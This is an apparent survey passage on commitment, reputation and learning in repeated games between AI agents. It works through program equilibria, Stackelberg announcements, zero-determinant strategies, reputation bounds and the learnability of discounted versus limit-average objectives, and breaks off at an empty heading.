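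Extra test runs do not always help. In another example, three pirates share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, but if any two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. Each of the others detects this independently at most 3/4 of the time, so both hire lawyers in at most 9/16 of cases, and the first pirate gets at least 10.75 on average. If they punish by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66. Under mild conditions on when programs halt, Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that only run one another cannot sustain full cooperation here without shared randomness. Tennenholtz's theorem therefore does not extend to such programs.

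The folk theorem does hold for payoffs that are *additively separable*, meaning that each agent's payoff is a sum of terms, each depending on a single agent's action. It covers strictly individually rational payoffs that agents can reach by randomising independently. With additive payoffs, it matters only how often each agent takes each action, not whether the agents' actions coincide, so independent detection does no harm.

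The running game is not additively separable, because defecting raises a player's payoff by 2 against a cooperator but only by 1 against a defector. If an exploited cooperator got −1 instead of 0, defecting would gain 2 in both cases, every punishment would lower the punished player's payoff by 4, and Oesterheld's program would deter all deviations for ε ≤ 1/2.

For AI agents, running the other program is more realistic than proving theorems about it, but each owner still has to give the others a working copy of the program it actually deploys.

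### Announcing a strategy for endless play

Sometimes only one agent, called the leader, can commit. It announces a strategy for endless play, and the other agent, the follower, then chooses its best response. Because the follower knows the leader's strategy, it only has to solve an ordinary decision problem. A guarantee therefore has to establish something different from a folk theorem, which leaves open which equilibrium the agents will reach.

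*The Adversarial Stackelberg Value in Quantitative Games* (Filiot, Gentilini and Raskin, 2020) studies this for games on graphs, in which each position belongs to one of two agents, who chooses the next position. Each move gives both agents a payoff. The *adversarial value* is the highest payoff the leader can secure if the follower breaks ties against the leader, and the *cooperative value* is the highest if the follower breaks them in the leader's favour.

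Under the limit average, the leader may be able to approach the adversarial value without ever reaching it. Suppose the leader moves first in each round of the running game. It announces the earlier three-round cycle, in which it exploits the follower twice, and threatens to defect forever if the follower ever defects. The follower averages 1 whether it follows the cycle or defects, but if it defects, the leader gets only 1 instead of 13/3. To give the follower a reason to comply, the leader must cooperate slightly more often. With 34 cooperative rounds in every 100, the follower averages 1.02 and the leader 4.32. The leader can get as close to 13/3 as it likes, but it can't guarantee 13/3 itself, because the follower would again do equally well by defecting. Filiot and colleagues prove with a similar example that this can happen in graph games.

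Under the overtaking criterion, the leader could keep the three-round cycle but replace an exploiting round with a cooperative one less and less often, say around rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The follower would comply because its total would eventually exceed what it could get by defecting. The leader would average the full 13/3 but would still have no best strategy, since a schedule with even rarer concessions would overtake this one.

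The follower may also have no best response. In one of Filiot and colleagues' games, the leader promises better terms the longer the follower waits before moving on. A follower who waits k rounds averages (2k + 1)/(k + 1), which is 1.5 for k = 1 and 1.9 for k = 9. The average approaches 2 but never reaches it, and waiting forever yields 0. The definition of the adversarial value under the limit average therefore uses responses within a small distance of the best. Under discounting, a best response always exists.

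Filiot and colleagues decide whether the leader can secure more than a given amount c by looking for a path through the graph on which the leader averages more than c and the follower averages some amount d. Wherever the follower could leave this path, the leader must have a reply after which either the follower gets less than d or the leader still gets more than c. Such a path exists exactly when the adversarial value is above c. The reply does not have to hold the follower to its minmax payoff or be one the leader would want to carry out.

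Because only two averages matter, these paths can simply repeat two cycles of the graph in the right proportions. A computer can quickly check a proposed pair of cycles and the replies that protect them, so the question is in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers are easy to verify, even if finding them may take very long. Filiot and colleagues also show how to compute the value.

### Small errors, large losses

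The best announcements are fragile because they leave the follower almost indifferent between complying and defecting. In the example above, the follower gains only 0.02 per round by complying. If the leader has overestimated the value of compliance and underestimated the value of defection by slightly more than 0.01 each, the follower defects and the leader's average drops from 4.32 to about 1.

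*Fragility and Robustness in Mean-payoff Adversarial Stackelberg Games* (Balachander, Guha and Raskin, 2020) describes a leader that can choose a risky or a safe strategy. Under the risky strategy, both players get 10 if the follower plays its best response, but another response gives the follower 9 and the leader 0. The safe strategy gives the leader 8. If the true payoffs differ from the model by up to 0.6, the follower may prefer the other response to the risky strategy, and the leader then gets 0.

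The remedy is to plan against every response that is nearly as good as the best. If each payoff may be wrong by up to e, the leader should consider all responses within 2e of the best, because one response may be worth e less than expected and another e more. A strategy that secures a payoff of v against all these responses still secures at least v − e in the true game. In the example, the leader then chooses the safe strategy and is guaranteed at least 7.4.

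In the running game, a leader that wants to tolerate errors of 0.1 should let the follower average 1.2 by cooperating in 40% of rounds. The leader then averages 4.2 in the model and at least 4.1 in the true game. The extra caution lowers the leader's average only slightly here. It also makes the optimum attainable, since Balachander and colleagues prove that some strategy always achieves the best robust value exactly, although that strategy may need unlimited memory. Deciding whether the robust value exceeds a given amount is also in NP. They left the robustness of discounted games for later work.

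Leaders do not need this precaution when the agents' interests are directly opposed. An error of e then lowers the secured payoff by at most e, because a follower's response that the model did not predict cannot be worse for the leader than the worst case already assumed.

### Discounting and an unsolved number problem

Discounting makes the exact question harder. It leads to the *target discounted-sum problem*, the problem of deciding, given a discount factor δ, two numbers a and b, and a target t, whether some infinite sequence of a's and b's has a discounted sum of exactly t. Nobody knows whether an algorithm exists that can decide this in every case.

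A simplified version of Filiot and colleagues' construction shows the connection. The follower first decides whether to take part. If it declines, it gets −t and the leader gets t − 1. If it takes part, the leader chooses a or b in each round, and the follower pays the leader that amount. The follower takes part only if the discounted total is at most t, and the leader gets t or more only if the total is at least t. The leader can therefore secure t if and only if some sequence of choices has a discounted total equal to the target t. The follower is then indifferent between the two options, so the construction concerns the cooperative value.

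*The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (Boker, Henzinger and Otop, 2025) relates the question to writing numbers in unusual bases. It is enough to consider payoffs of 0 and 1. A sequence of these payoffs with discount factor δ can be read as the digits of a number in base 1/δ. For example, δ = 2/5 gives base 5/2, in which 0.101010… equals 10/21.

- If δ ≥ 1/2, these digits can represent every number in the possible range, so the answer is immediate.
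- If δ is 1 divided by a whole number, the base is an ordinary one and the problem is also solved.
- For other values below 1/2, there is at most one suitable sequence. A computer can confirm that none exists, if that is the case, but it may search forever if one does.

Restrictions on the sequence can bring the difficulty back even for patient agents, whose discount factors are above 1/2. Boker and colleagues point out that if every second entry must be 0, a problem with δ = 2/3 becomes one with δ² = 4/9. A game graph can impose such a restriction. At δ = 0.9, a leader that can choose only in every seventh round faces the problem at 0.9⁷, or about 0.48.

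Hitting a target exactly may also require unlimited memory. Filiot and colleagues give a game with δ = 2/3 in which the leader reaches its best value only with a sequence of 0s and 1s that no finite machine can produce.

These obstacles concern exact values. For approximate values, Filiot and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always decide whether the value the leader can secure is above or below c, provided it differs from c by more than a fixed margin. This holds for both the cooperative and the adversarial value. Payoffs in the distant future add too little to matter, so the leader can follow a finite plan and then switch to a simple rule. With payoffs of up to 5 and δ = 0.9, everything after 66 rounds adds less than 0.05 to the discounted sum. The approximate problem can still take very long to solve, because it is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

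*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) examines the problem of deciding whether a game has an equilibrium in which each agent's payoff lies within given bounds. Under discounting, this is at least as hard as the target problem, for both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria. Under the limit average, an algorithm can solve the subgame-perfect version, but the problem is NP-complete.

In *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem*, Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026) still listed the original problem as open in September 2026. They solved a version in which a random process with finitely many states generates the payoffs and the task is to compute the probability of hitting the target exactly. They also solved games in which an agent with finite memory tries to hit a target. In one of their decision problems, a strategy with unlimited memory is certain to hit the target,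 while every strategy with finite memory has probability 0 of hitting it.

These results favour stating guarantees about discounted payoffs with a margin. A guarantee of "at least 2.9" may be checkable when "at least 3" is not, and designers rarely know the payoffs precisely enough for the difference to matter.

### Fixing a relation between two agents' payoffs

A leader's announcement works only if the follower responds sensibly. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that an agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can impose a linear relation between the two agents' long-run payoffs whatever the other agent does. They called these strategies *zero-determinant strategies*, after a determinant that equals zero in the derivation.

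These strategies need to remember only the last round. Each row below gives the probability of cooperating after each outcome, with the committed agent's action first.

| Relation imposed | Both cooperated | Cooperated, partner defected | Defected, partner cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner averages 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Extortion: own gain above 1 is three times the partner's | 11/13 | 1/2 | 7/26 | 0 |
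| Generosity: own loss below 3 is three times the partner's | 1 | 2/11 | 1 | 4/11 |

The first row shows most easily how this works. Compare the probability of cooperating next with what the agent has just done, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. After mutual cooperation, the change is 2/3 − 1 = −1/3. After the other three outcomes it is −1, 2/3 and 1/3. The partner's payoffs in these four cases are 3, 5, 0 and 1, so the change is always

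(2 − partner's payoff) / 3

The committed agent thus becomes less cooperative whenever the partner gets more than 2, and more cooperative whenever the partner gets less. Its probability of cooperating stays between 0 and 1, so over any number of rounds these changes add up to at most 1 in either direction. After n rounds, the partner's expected total is therefore within 3 of 2n, and its average tends to 2. This holds for any partner strategy, so a longer memory does not help the partner.

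The committed agent controls the relation but not its own payoff, which depends on the partner:

| Strategy | Constant cooperator: own payoff, partner's payoff | Constant defector: own payoff, partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Partner averages 2 | 3.67, 2 | 0.75, 2 |
| Extortion | 3.73, 1.91 | 1, 1 |
| Generosity | 3, 3 | 0.69, 2.23 |

Against the first strategy, a partner gets the same limit average however it plays. Under the overtaking criterion, the partner may still care how it plays, because its total after n rounds can vary by a few units around 2n.

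### The discounted version and the first move

With discounting, the same argument leaves a trace of the first round. Let p₀ be the probability that the committed agent cooperates at the start. To hold the partner's discounted score at exactly 2, the agent must choose its later probabilities so that after each outcome

δ × (probability of cooperating next) + (1 − δ) × p₀ − (1 if it just cooperated, otherwise 0) = b × (2 − partner's payoff)

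for some fixed positive number b. All the probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, which is impossible if δ is too low. The minimum depends on the first move:

| First move | Holding the partner to 2 needs δ ≥ |
|---|---|
| Defect | 2/3 |
| Flip a fair coin | 1/2 |
| Cooperate | 3/4 |

At δ = 1/2, the agent starts with a coin flip. It then always cooperates after mutual cooperation, cooperates half the time after exploiting its partner, and defects otherwise. A constant defector gets an average of 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a discounted score of 2. With the right first move, the agent can fix the partner's score anywhere from 1 to 3 if δ ≥ 1/2, the same threshold as for grim play. Genki Ichinose and Naoki Masuda derived general minimum discount factors for all three kinds of strategy in 2018.

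For extortion and generosity, the relation itself determines the first move. An extortioner that meets a constant defector must end up with a payoff of exactly 1, as its partner does, so it cannot cooperate even once and has to start by defecting. A generous agent that meets a constant cooperator must end up with exactly 3, so it has to start by cooperating.

No agent can impose exactly equal payoffs when the discount factor δ is below 1. Tit for tat equalises long-run averages, because the first round does not affect them, but at δ = 0.9 a constant defector scores 1.4 against it while tit for tat scores 0.9.

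Let χ be the factor in the relation, which is 3 in the table of strategies above. In the running game, extortion and generosity both require

δ ≥ (2χ + 3) / (4χ + 1)

This is 0.78 for χ = 2, 0.69 for χ = 3 and 0.56 for χ = 10. Relations closer to equality need more patience, because the unequal first round then matters more.

Two generous agents form a Nash equilibrium in which both score 3. If one of them could get more than 3 by deviating, the relation between their scores would give the other more than 3 as well, but no outcome gives both players more than 3. Grim play needs less patience, but a generous agent returns to cooperation after an accidental defection.

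Extortion gives an adaptive partner a reason to cooperate, since cooperating more raises the partner's own payoff along with the extortioner's. But if both agents can commit and both announce extortion with a factor of 3, each agent's gain above 1 must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both gains are zero, so both agents get 1, as they would if they always defected.

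## Committing through reputation

An agent that cannot publish its program or announce a strategy may still benefit if others think there is a small chance that it is a *commitment type*, an agent that always follows one fixed strategy whatever its payoffs. A normal agent, which cares about payoffs, can imitate that type until the others expect it to keep following the fixed strategy. Reputation can therefore guarantee a lower bound on the agent's payoff, which a folk theorem does not. The bound depends on how patient each agent is and how much of the record the others see.

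### A patient agent facing short-lived ones

*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) uses the example of a seller that meets a new customer in every round. Each customer chooses between a custom and a standard product, knowing the seller's past efforts but not its current one.

| | Customer buys custom | Customer buys standard |
|---|---|---|
| Seller makes a high effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
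| Seller makes a low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round the seller always prefers low effort, so customers buy the standard product and the seller gets a payoff of 1. If it could commit to high effort, it would get 2. Without commitment types, a patient seller can get any payoff from 1 to 2 in equilibrium.

Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the seller is a type that always makes a high effort. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, prove that a patient normal seller then gets nearly 2 in every Nash equilibrium. The proof lets the normal seller imitate the committed one and counts how often this can surprise customers. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, sets it out in a few steps:

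1. Let μ be the prior probability of the commitment type, and π_t the probability with which customers expect high effort in round t. When they then see high effort, Bayes' rule divides the probability of the commitment type by π_t. After rounds 0 to t it stands at μ / (π₀ × π₁ × … × π_t).
2. This probability cannot exceed 1, so the product cannot fall below μ. At most ln μ / ln π rounds can therefore have a π_t of π or less.
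3. Customers buy the custom product whenever they expect high effort with a probability above 1/2. With μ = 0.01, ln μ / ln(1/2) is about 6.6, so at most six customers buy the standard product.

In the worst case these are the first six customers, and the seller gets 0 from each. Imitation then scores

(1 − δ⁶) × 0 + δ⁶ × 2

which is 1.06 at δ = 0.9, 1.88 at δ = 0.99 and 1.99 at δ = 0.999. No equilibrium can give the seller less, because it could switch to imitation. A much smaller prior costs surprisingly little. One chance in a million allows 19 surprises, and the bound at δ = 0.99 is still 1.65.

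The same count also gives guarantees under the other criteria. Under the limit average, six bad rounds do not affect the payoff, so the seller gets at least 2. Under overtaking, the seller's running total cannot permanently fall more than 12 behind the total from a steady 2 per round.

The bound holds whatever other types are possible. Customers only have to expect high effort, not believe that the seller is committed to it, but they must be able to observe the seller's effort. Levine and Fudenberg warn that the result needs modification when the agents move in turn, because different strategies may then look the same. For example, if customers first decide whether to buy, those who don't will never learn what effort the seller would have made.

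The bound also applies to the seller's payoff and leaves its behavior fairly open. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (Li and Pei, 2021) computes the lowest frequency with which a patient agent can play its commitment action in equilibrium. For this seller, the minimum is one third. In that equilibrium, customers buy the custom product in two thirds of the rounds, and the seller makes a high effort in half of those rounds. The customers' average payoff is about 1.33 instead of 3.

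### When the opponent also looks ahead

A short-lived customer who expects high effort plays the best reply, but a long-lived opponent may not, because it also has to consider how the other agent would react. *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests* (Schmidt, 1992) gives an example in which both agents get 10 if they coordinate on a good outcome and at most 1 otherwise. Agent 1 is normal with probability 0.8 and committed to the good action with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.1, it plays the good action until agent 2 departs from a certain pattern, and then the bad action forever.

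The pattern is 19 good actions followed by a bad one, which gives both agents an average of 9.5. Agent 2 knows it will face the good action in every round, but if it also played the good action in round 20, it could expect at most 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 from then on. Mailath and Samuelson adapt the example so that agent 1 ends up with little more than 1.

The opponent has no reason to fear punishment if the commitment action already holds it to its minmax payoff. Schmidt says such games have *conflicting interests*. The standard example is the chain-store game, in which an incumbent firm faces a possible entrant. The payoffs here come from *Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests* (Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer, 2005).

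| | Entrant stays out | Entrant enters |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent fights | 2, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Incumbent yields | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The incumbent would like to commit to fighting, which keeps the entrant out and leaves the entrant with its minmax payoff of 0. A long-lived entrant may still enter to test whether the incumbent is committed. With a discount factor of 0.9, the entrant would gain 10 in total if the incumbent yielded now and forever, against a loss of 1 if the incumbent fights. A test is therefore justified if the chance of yielding is at least 1 in 11. The table shows how many tests a 1% prior on commitment allows, and the payoff to an incumbent that fights them all.

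| Entrant's δ | Chance of yielding that justifies a test | Most tests | Score if incumbent's δ = 0.99 | Score if incumbent's δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (short-lived) | 1/2 | 6 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| 0.9 | 1/11 | 48 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 0.99 | 1/101 | 462 | 0.02 | 1.26 |

The entrant may keep testing the incumbent in the hope that it will surrender later, but Schmidt proves that the number of tests is finite for any fixed discount factor of the entrant. As the incumbent's discount factor approaches 1, its payoff in every Nash equilibrium therefore rises to at least 2, whatever other types are possible. This result requires the incumbent to be much more patient than the entrant.

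Schmidt also shows that conflicting interests are necessary. In any other game, apart from trivial ones in which commitment gains nothing, there is some set of possible types for which an equilibrium gives agent 1 less than its commitment payoff, no matter how much more patient it is than the other agent. Sometimes both agents may be commitment types and both would gain from a reputation. In the chain-store game, for example, the entrant would like a reputation for always entering. The advantage then goes to the agent that is sufficiently more patient or sufficiently more likely to be committed.

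### No discounting

Thomas and Cripps (1995), in *Reputation and Commitment in Two-Person Repeated Games Without Discounting*, extend the bound beyond games of conflicting interests. If an agent may be committed to a certain action, its opponent's long-run payoff against that action must be at least the opponent's minmax payoff. The agent is therefore guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it can get when this condition holds.

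In one example game, agent 1's favourite outcome pays 3 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2, agent 2's favourite pays 1 and 3, and a failure to coordinate pays both nothing. Agent 2's minmax payoff is 3/4. If agent 1 may be committed to its favourite action, agent 2 has to go along at least three quarters of the time, so agent 1 averages at least 9/4. In the chain-store game, the same reasoning gives the incumbent the full 2. Thomas and Cripps show that no better bound holds in general, and that theirs still holds when there are other types and uncertainty about both agents.

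Schmidt warns against assuming that this result holds for any two very patient agents, because the limit average doesn't reflect their *relative* patience. In some games of conflicting interests, agent 1's payoff can stay below its commitment payoff even as both discount factors approach 1 at similar speeds.

### Equal patience

Reputation usually adds nothing when agents are equally patient. Chan (2000), in *On the Non-Existence of Reputation Effects in Two-Person Infinitely-Repeated Games*, proves that the folk theorem still holds if commitment types are rare enough, because the opponent can take so long to test an agent that a reputation is not worth building. Cripps and colleagues name two exceptions. In the first, the commitment action is also dominant in the stage game. In the second, called *strictly conflicting interests*, agent 2's best reply to agent 1's commitment action gives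 agent 1 its highest feasible and individually rational payoff and holds agent 2 to its minmax. The chain-store game meets this second condition.

To show why interests matter so much, they compare it with a game of common interests:

| | Agent 2 plays left | Agent 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays up | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 plays down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose agent 2 will play right for one last round, and one more "up" will convince it to play left forever. Agent 1 randomises in this round, so playing up and playing down must give it the same score. Playing up brings it 0 now and 1 in every later round, for a score of δ. Agent 2's payoffs are identical to agent 1's, so it scores δ too.

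Agent 2 could switch to left early. To prevent this, the agents can threaten to play down and right forever if agent 1 plays down while agent 2 plays left. Switching early then scores 1 if agent 1 plays up and 0 if it plays down. Agent 2 therefore waits as long as agent 1 plays down with probability at least 1 − δ, which is 1% at δ = 0.99. At that probability, agent 2 expects up with 99% probability, so seeing it hardly changes agent 2's belief.

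With a 1% prior, extending the calculation to earlier rounds gives an equilibrium in which agent 2 can hold out for about 170 rounds at δ = 0.99 and about 1,720 at δ = 0.999. Agent 1 scores about 0.18 in both cases, although its commitment payoff is 1. More patience doesn't help agent 1, because agent 2 can hold out proportionally longer.

In the chain-store game, suppose the entrant will enter once more and, if the incumbent fights, stay out forever. Fighting gives the incumbent 0 now and 2 in every later round. Yielding gives it 1 now, so it is indifferent between the two only if yielding is followed by almost 2 per round, which requires the entrant to stay out almost always. The entrant therefore gains at most 2 in total when the incumbent yields, however patient the entrant is. It loses 1 from a fight, so it enters only if the incumbent yields with a probability of at least 1/3. Each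 fight then raises the probability that the incumbent is the commitment type by a factor of at least 1.5.

The entrant can gain more if the incumbent yields in an earlier round. With k rounds of entry left, it gains at most 2k, so it enters only if the incumbent yields with probability at least 1/(2k + 1). With a 1% prior, such an equilibrium can contain at most about 7,850 rounds of entry at any δ. The incumbent's score therefore approaches 2 as δ approaches 1, but slowly. At δ = 0.99999, this bound guarantees the incumbent 1.85.

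Cripps and colleagues prove that the incumbent's payoff approaches 2 in every Nash equilibrium, but under narrower conditions than Schmidt's. Only one agent's type may be uncertain, and types other than the normal and the committed one must be rare. An entrant that thought it was likely facing a type that rewards persistent entry could keep entering for much longer.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the running prisoner's dilemma, none of these bounds exceeds the minmax payoff. The best fixed action to commit to is defection, but the other agent responds by defecting too, so a reputation for defecting secures a payoff of only 1. A reputation for unconditional cooperation gives the other agent a reason to exploit it by defecting. Schmidt concedes that the theorem "has no bite" here, since an agent's problem is to commit to cooperating.

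To be useful, an agent's reputation must be for playing a strategy that responds to the other agent. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a small chance that an agent is playing tit for tat can sustain cooperation through most of a long game with a known last round, where backward reasoning would otherwise lead both agents to defect throughout. But Fudenberg and Maskin found that suitably chosen rare types can support any feasible payoffs above the minmax in such games, so the prediction depends on which types the agents consider possible.

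Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues (1996), in *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent*, obtain a strong bound by assuming that agent 1 sees agent 2's actions with some noise. The result also requires agent 2 to consider it possible that agent 1 follows any given deterministic strategy with limited memory. If agent 2 is patient and agent 1 is far more patient, agent 1 gets nearly the highest feasible payoff that leaves agent 2 its minmax payoff. In the running game, agent 1 gets 13/3, minus a small amount for errors.

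Noise helps here, although it made cooperation harder in the partnership game. It triggers each reward and punishment in agent 1's strategy from time to time, so agent 2 learns how agent 1 reacts and does not have to guard against unknown punishments. With less noise, agent 1 must be more patient.

Evans and Thomas (1997), in *Reputation and Experimentation in Repeated Games with Two Long-Run Players*, reach a similar bound without noise. Their commitment type punishes each further departure from its plan for longer than the last. In the running game, it could defect for k rounds and then repeat a cycle that gives the opponent slightly more than 1 on average. If the opponent deviates, it moves on to k + 1 rounds of defection. A patient opponent eventually finds it worthwhile to try complying. Mailath and Samuelson point out that no finite machine can carry out punishments that grow without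 limit, so an opponent that considers only finite machines would rule this type out. They also doubt that agents would naturally suspect one another of such elaborate strategies.

### Short logs

So far the other agents have seen the whole history. If they instead receive noisy signals about a normal agent indefinitely, they eventually learn that it is normal, as Mailath and Samuelson report. The discounted bound still holds because this learning can take a long time, but the bound does not describe play in the distant future.

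A reputation can last when customers see only a short log. In a simple version of Qingmin Liu's model that Mailath and Samuelson present, each customer in the table above sees only the seller's previous effort, and at least half of all sellers are committed to high effort. After a high effort, customers buy the custom product and a normal seller exploits them by making a low effort. After a low effort, a normal seller makes a high effort half the time, and customers buy the custom product slightly less than half the time. The normal seller therefore keeps rebuilding and exploiting its reputation, making a high effort in a third of the rounds and scoring exactly 2.

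Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, finds a bound that holds for logs of any length. Customers see how often the seller made each effort in the last K rounds, but not in which order, and they don't know how long it has been active. High effort must cost the seller less when customers trust it. Suppose it costs 1 with the custom product, as before, but 1.5 with the standard one, so that the seller gets −0.5 instead of 0. With a 1% prior and δ above about 0.995, a normal seller gets at least

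(1 − δ^K) × (−0.5) + δ^K × 2

in every equilibrium. At δ = 0.999 this is 1.98 for a log of 10 rounds and 1.76 for a log of 100.

The proof uses the fact that once such a seller loses a clean record by shirking, it never restores it. If restoring the record were worthwhile when customers distrust the seller and effort is expensive, keeping it clean would have been worthwhile when effort was cheap. A normal seller therefore shirks with a clean record at most once, so customers who see a clean record can expect high effort.

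Longer logs can even make customers worse off. If a seller shirks once every K rounds, customers who see one lapse in the last K rounds think the chance of another in the current round is only about 1/K. When K is large, they keep buying the custom product, so the seller has no reason to stop shirking. Pei proves that customers get close to their best possible payoff in *all* equilibria only if K is below a certain cutoff.

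Designers of agent logs should check this result's conditions before relying on it. In a related model where customers see the exact order of the last K actions and at least one earlier customer's choice, Pei found an equilibrium in which the seller gets its minmax payoff. The prisoner's dilemma used as the running example also violates the condition on costs, because an agent gives up more payoff by cooperating when its partner cooperates.

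### Records that an agent can erase

An agent or its owner may also be able to delete entries from the agent's record. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, studies a seller that is either honest or opportunistic. An honest seller always makes a high effort and never deletes anything. An opportunistic seller can erase its latest action at a cost c, which is lower than the cost of high effort. Customers see the remaining entries but not how many are missing.

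Here the two components of δ have different effects. Hold the seller's time preference fixed and let the probability that it stays in business approach 1. In every equilibrium, an opportunistic seller then gets at most

minmax payoff + c(1 − δ)/δ

With the payoffs in the first table, c = 0.5 and δ = 0.99, this is about 1.005, while a seller that could not erase its record would be guaranteed 1.88 with a 1% prior. The result holds even if 99% of sellers are honest.

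Deletion matters because it lets a seller shirk and keep its current standing with little loss. The seller therefore makes a high effort only if its future payoff rises quickly with each good entry, which limits how long building a full reputation can take. But honest sellers that stay in business for a long time have long records, so customers distrust short records and trust grows slowly. If sellers are active for long enough, this slow growth conflicts with the quick rise in payoff needed to motivate high effort. An opportunistic seller must then sometimes reveal itself at the start, and it does so only if its equilibrium payoff is already close to the minmax.

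Pei considers honest sellers that commit to disclosing only part of their history, for example half of it. With long-lived sellers, no such policy gives an opportunistic seller more than it would get if customers saw nothing. Limiting disclosure therefore helps only when honest sellers are common enough for customers to trust a seller without any record. A log that displays the number of deleted entries would address the problem more directly, because a single deletion would then expose an opportunistic agent.

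## Estimating long-run payoffs from finite data

The guarantees so far assume that an agent knows how the others' strategies will respond to it. A deployed agent often has to learn this from finitely many rounds of experience. Whether those rounds are enough depends on the payoff criterion, even in the simplest case, where the other agents' strategies are unknown but fixed.

Opponents with fixed strategies are in effect part of the environment. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, write out the decision problem that a single agent then faces. It works like a stochastic game with one player, in which the state might be the partner's last few moves. The agent knows the payoffs but has to estimate the transition probabilities, which govern how the state changes. (Opponents who adapt, or who punish an agent for experimenting, make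 this harder.)

### Which objectives an agent can learn

In this literature, an objective is a rule that scores every infinite sequence of states and actions. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, ask when a number of samples fixed in advance is enough to find a near-optimal strategy with high probability. If such a number exists, the objective is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct"). The number can depend on the permitted error ε, the permitted probability of failure, and how many states and actions there are, but not on the transition probabilities, because the agent does not know them.

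Their main theorem gives a simple sufficient condition. An objective is *uniformly continuous* if, for every ε, there is a number of rounds T such that any two paths with the same first T rounds have scores within ε of each other. Every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. The proof replaces the endless problem with one that ends:

1. Choose T so that nothing after round T can change the score by more than ε/3.
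2. Score each path as if it continued in some standard way after round T.
3. Treat every possible history of up to T rounds as a state of its own, and pay out the whole score in round T. This is an ordinary problem with a known last round, for which learning algorithms with guarantees already exist.
4. Solve it to within ε/3. The change in step 2 can cost another ε/3 for the strategy found and ε/3 for the best one, so the result is within ε of the best.

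Discounting qualifies because the weight of all payoffs after the first T rounds is δ^T, which shrinks to zero. The quantity 1/(1 − δ) is known as the *effective horizon*, and the weight beyond a few effective horizons is negligible:

| δ | Effective horizon | Rounds until less than 1% of the weight remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,603 |

In the running example, a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs between 0 and 5, two payoff streams that agree for the first 459 rounds have discounted averages that differ by less than 0.05 when δ = 0.99.

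The construction in the proof is impractical for this purpose, since 459 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma have about 10^276 possible histories. Plain discounted sums can be estimated with much less computation. The theorem is useful because it also covers less standard objectives, such as *reward machines*, in which the payoff of a round can depend on earlier events. An owner could use a reward machine to give an agent a higher payoff for restoring cooperation after a breakdown.

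The limit average is not uniformly continuous. Two streams can both have a payoff of 3 in each of the first million rounds and still have limit averages of 3 and 1, if one continues with 3s and the other switches to 1s. The same gap is possible after any number of shared rounds.

Discontinuity alone does not show that the limit average is unlearnable, because some discontinuous objectives are learnable. Yang and colleagues give an objective that scores 0 for the path a, b, a, a, b, a, a, a, b and so on, and 1 for every other path. It is discontinuous because a path can match this one for any finite number of steps and still score 1. But a finite machine in a finite environment has zero probability of producing a pattern that never repeats, so every such machine gets the full score and the agent can choose any of them without data.

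### A rare transition

Suppose an agent chooses in each round between a safe action, which pays 1/2, and a risky one, which pays 1 but causes a breakdown with probability p. After a breakdown, every payoff is 0.

If p = 0, always taking the risk averages 1. If p is one in a million, a breakdown is certain to happen eventually, so the same strategy has a long-run average of 0 and the safe action is better. Under discounting the strategy scores

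(1 − δ) / (1 − δ(1 − p))

which at δ = 0.99 is about 0.9999, so the danger hardly matters.

No strategy does well under the limit average in both cases. To average 0.8 when p = 0, it must have at least a 60% chance of taking the risk again and again without end. For any p above 0, it then averages at most 0.2. The agent therefore has to find out which case it is in. Its chance of seeing a breakdown in N samples is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, as Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, calculate for a similar example:

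| Samples of the risky action | p = one in a million | p = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 95% | 0.3% |

For any N, there is a positive p so small that the data will almost certainly look as they would if p were 0. A learning algorithm then chooses the same strategy in both cases, and that strategy is bad in at least one of them. The limit average is therefore not PAC-learnable.

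Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for safety objectives, which ask an agent never to enter a bad state. Their result carries over to limit averages because one can express a safety objective as a payoff of 1 per round until the agent enters a bad state and 0 from then on. The underlying difference they identify is that the best strategy for a slightly wrong model of the environment is still nearly the best in the true environment under discounting, but can be the worst under the limit average.

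Raising δ does not avoid the problem. In the example, the safe action has the higher discounted payoff only if δ is above 1/(1 + p), or about 0.999999 when p is one in a million. A designer who wants to use discounting in place of the limit average therefore has to know roughly how small p could be.

### Rare punishments

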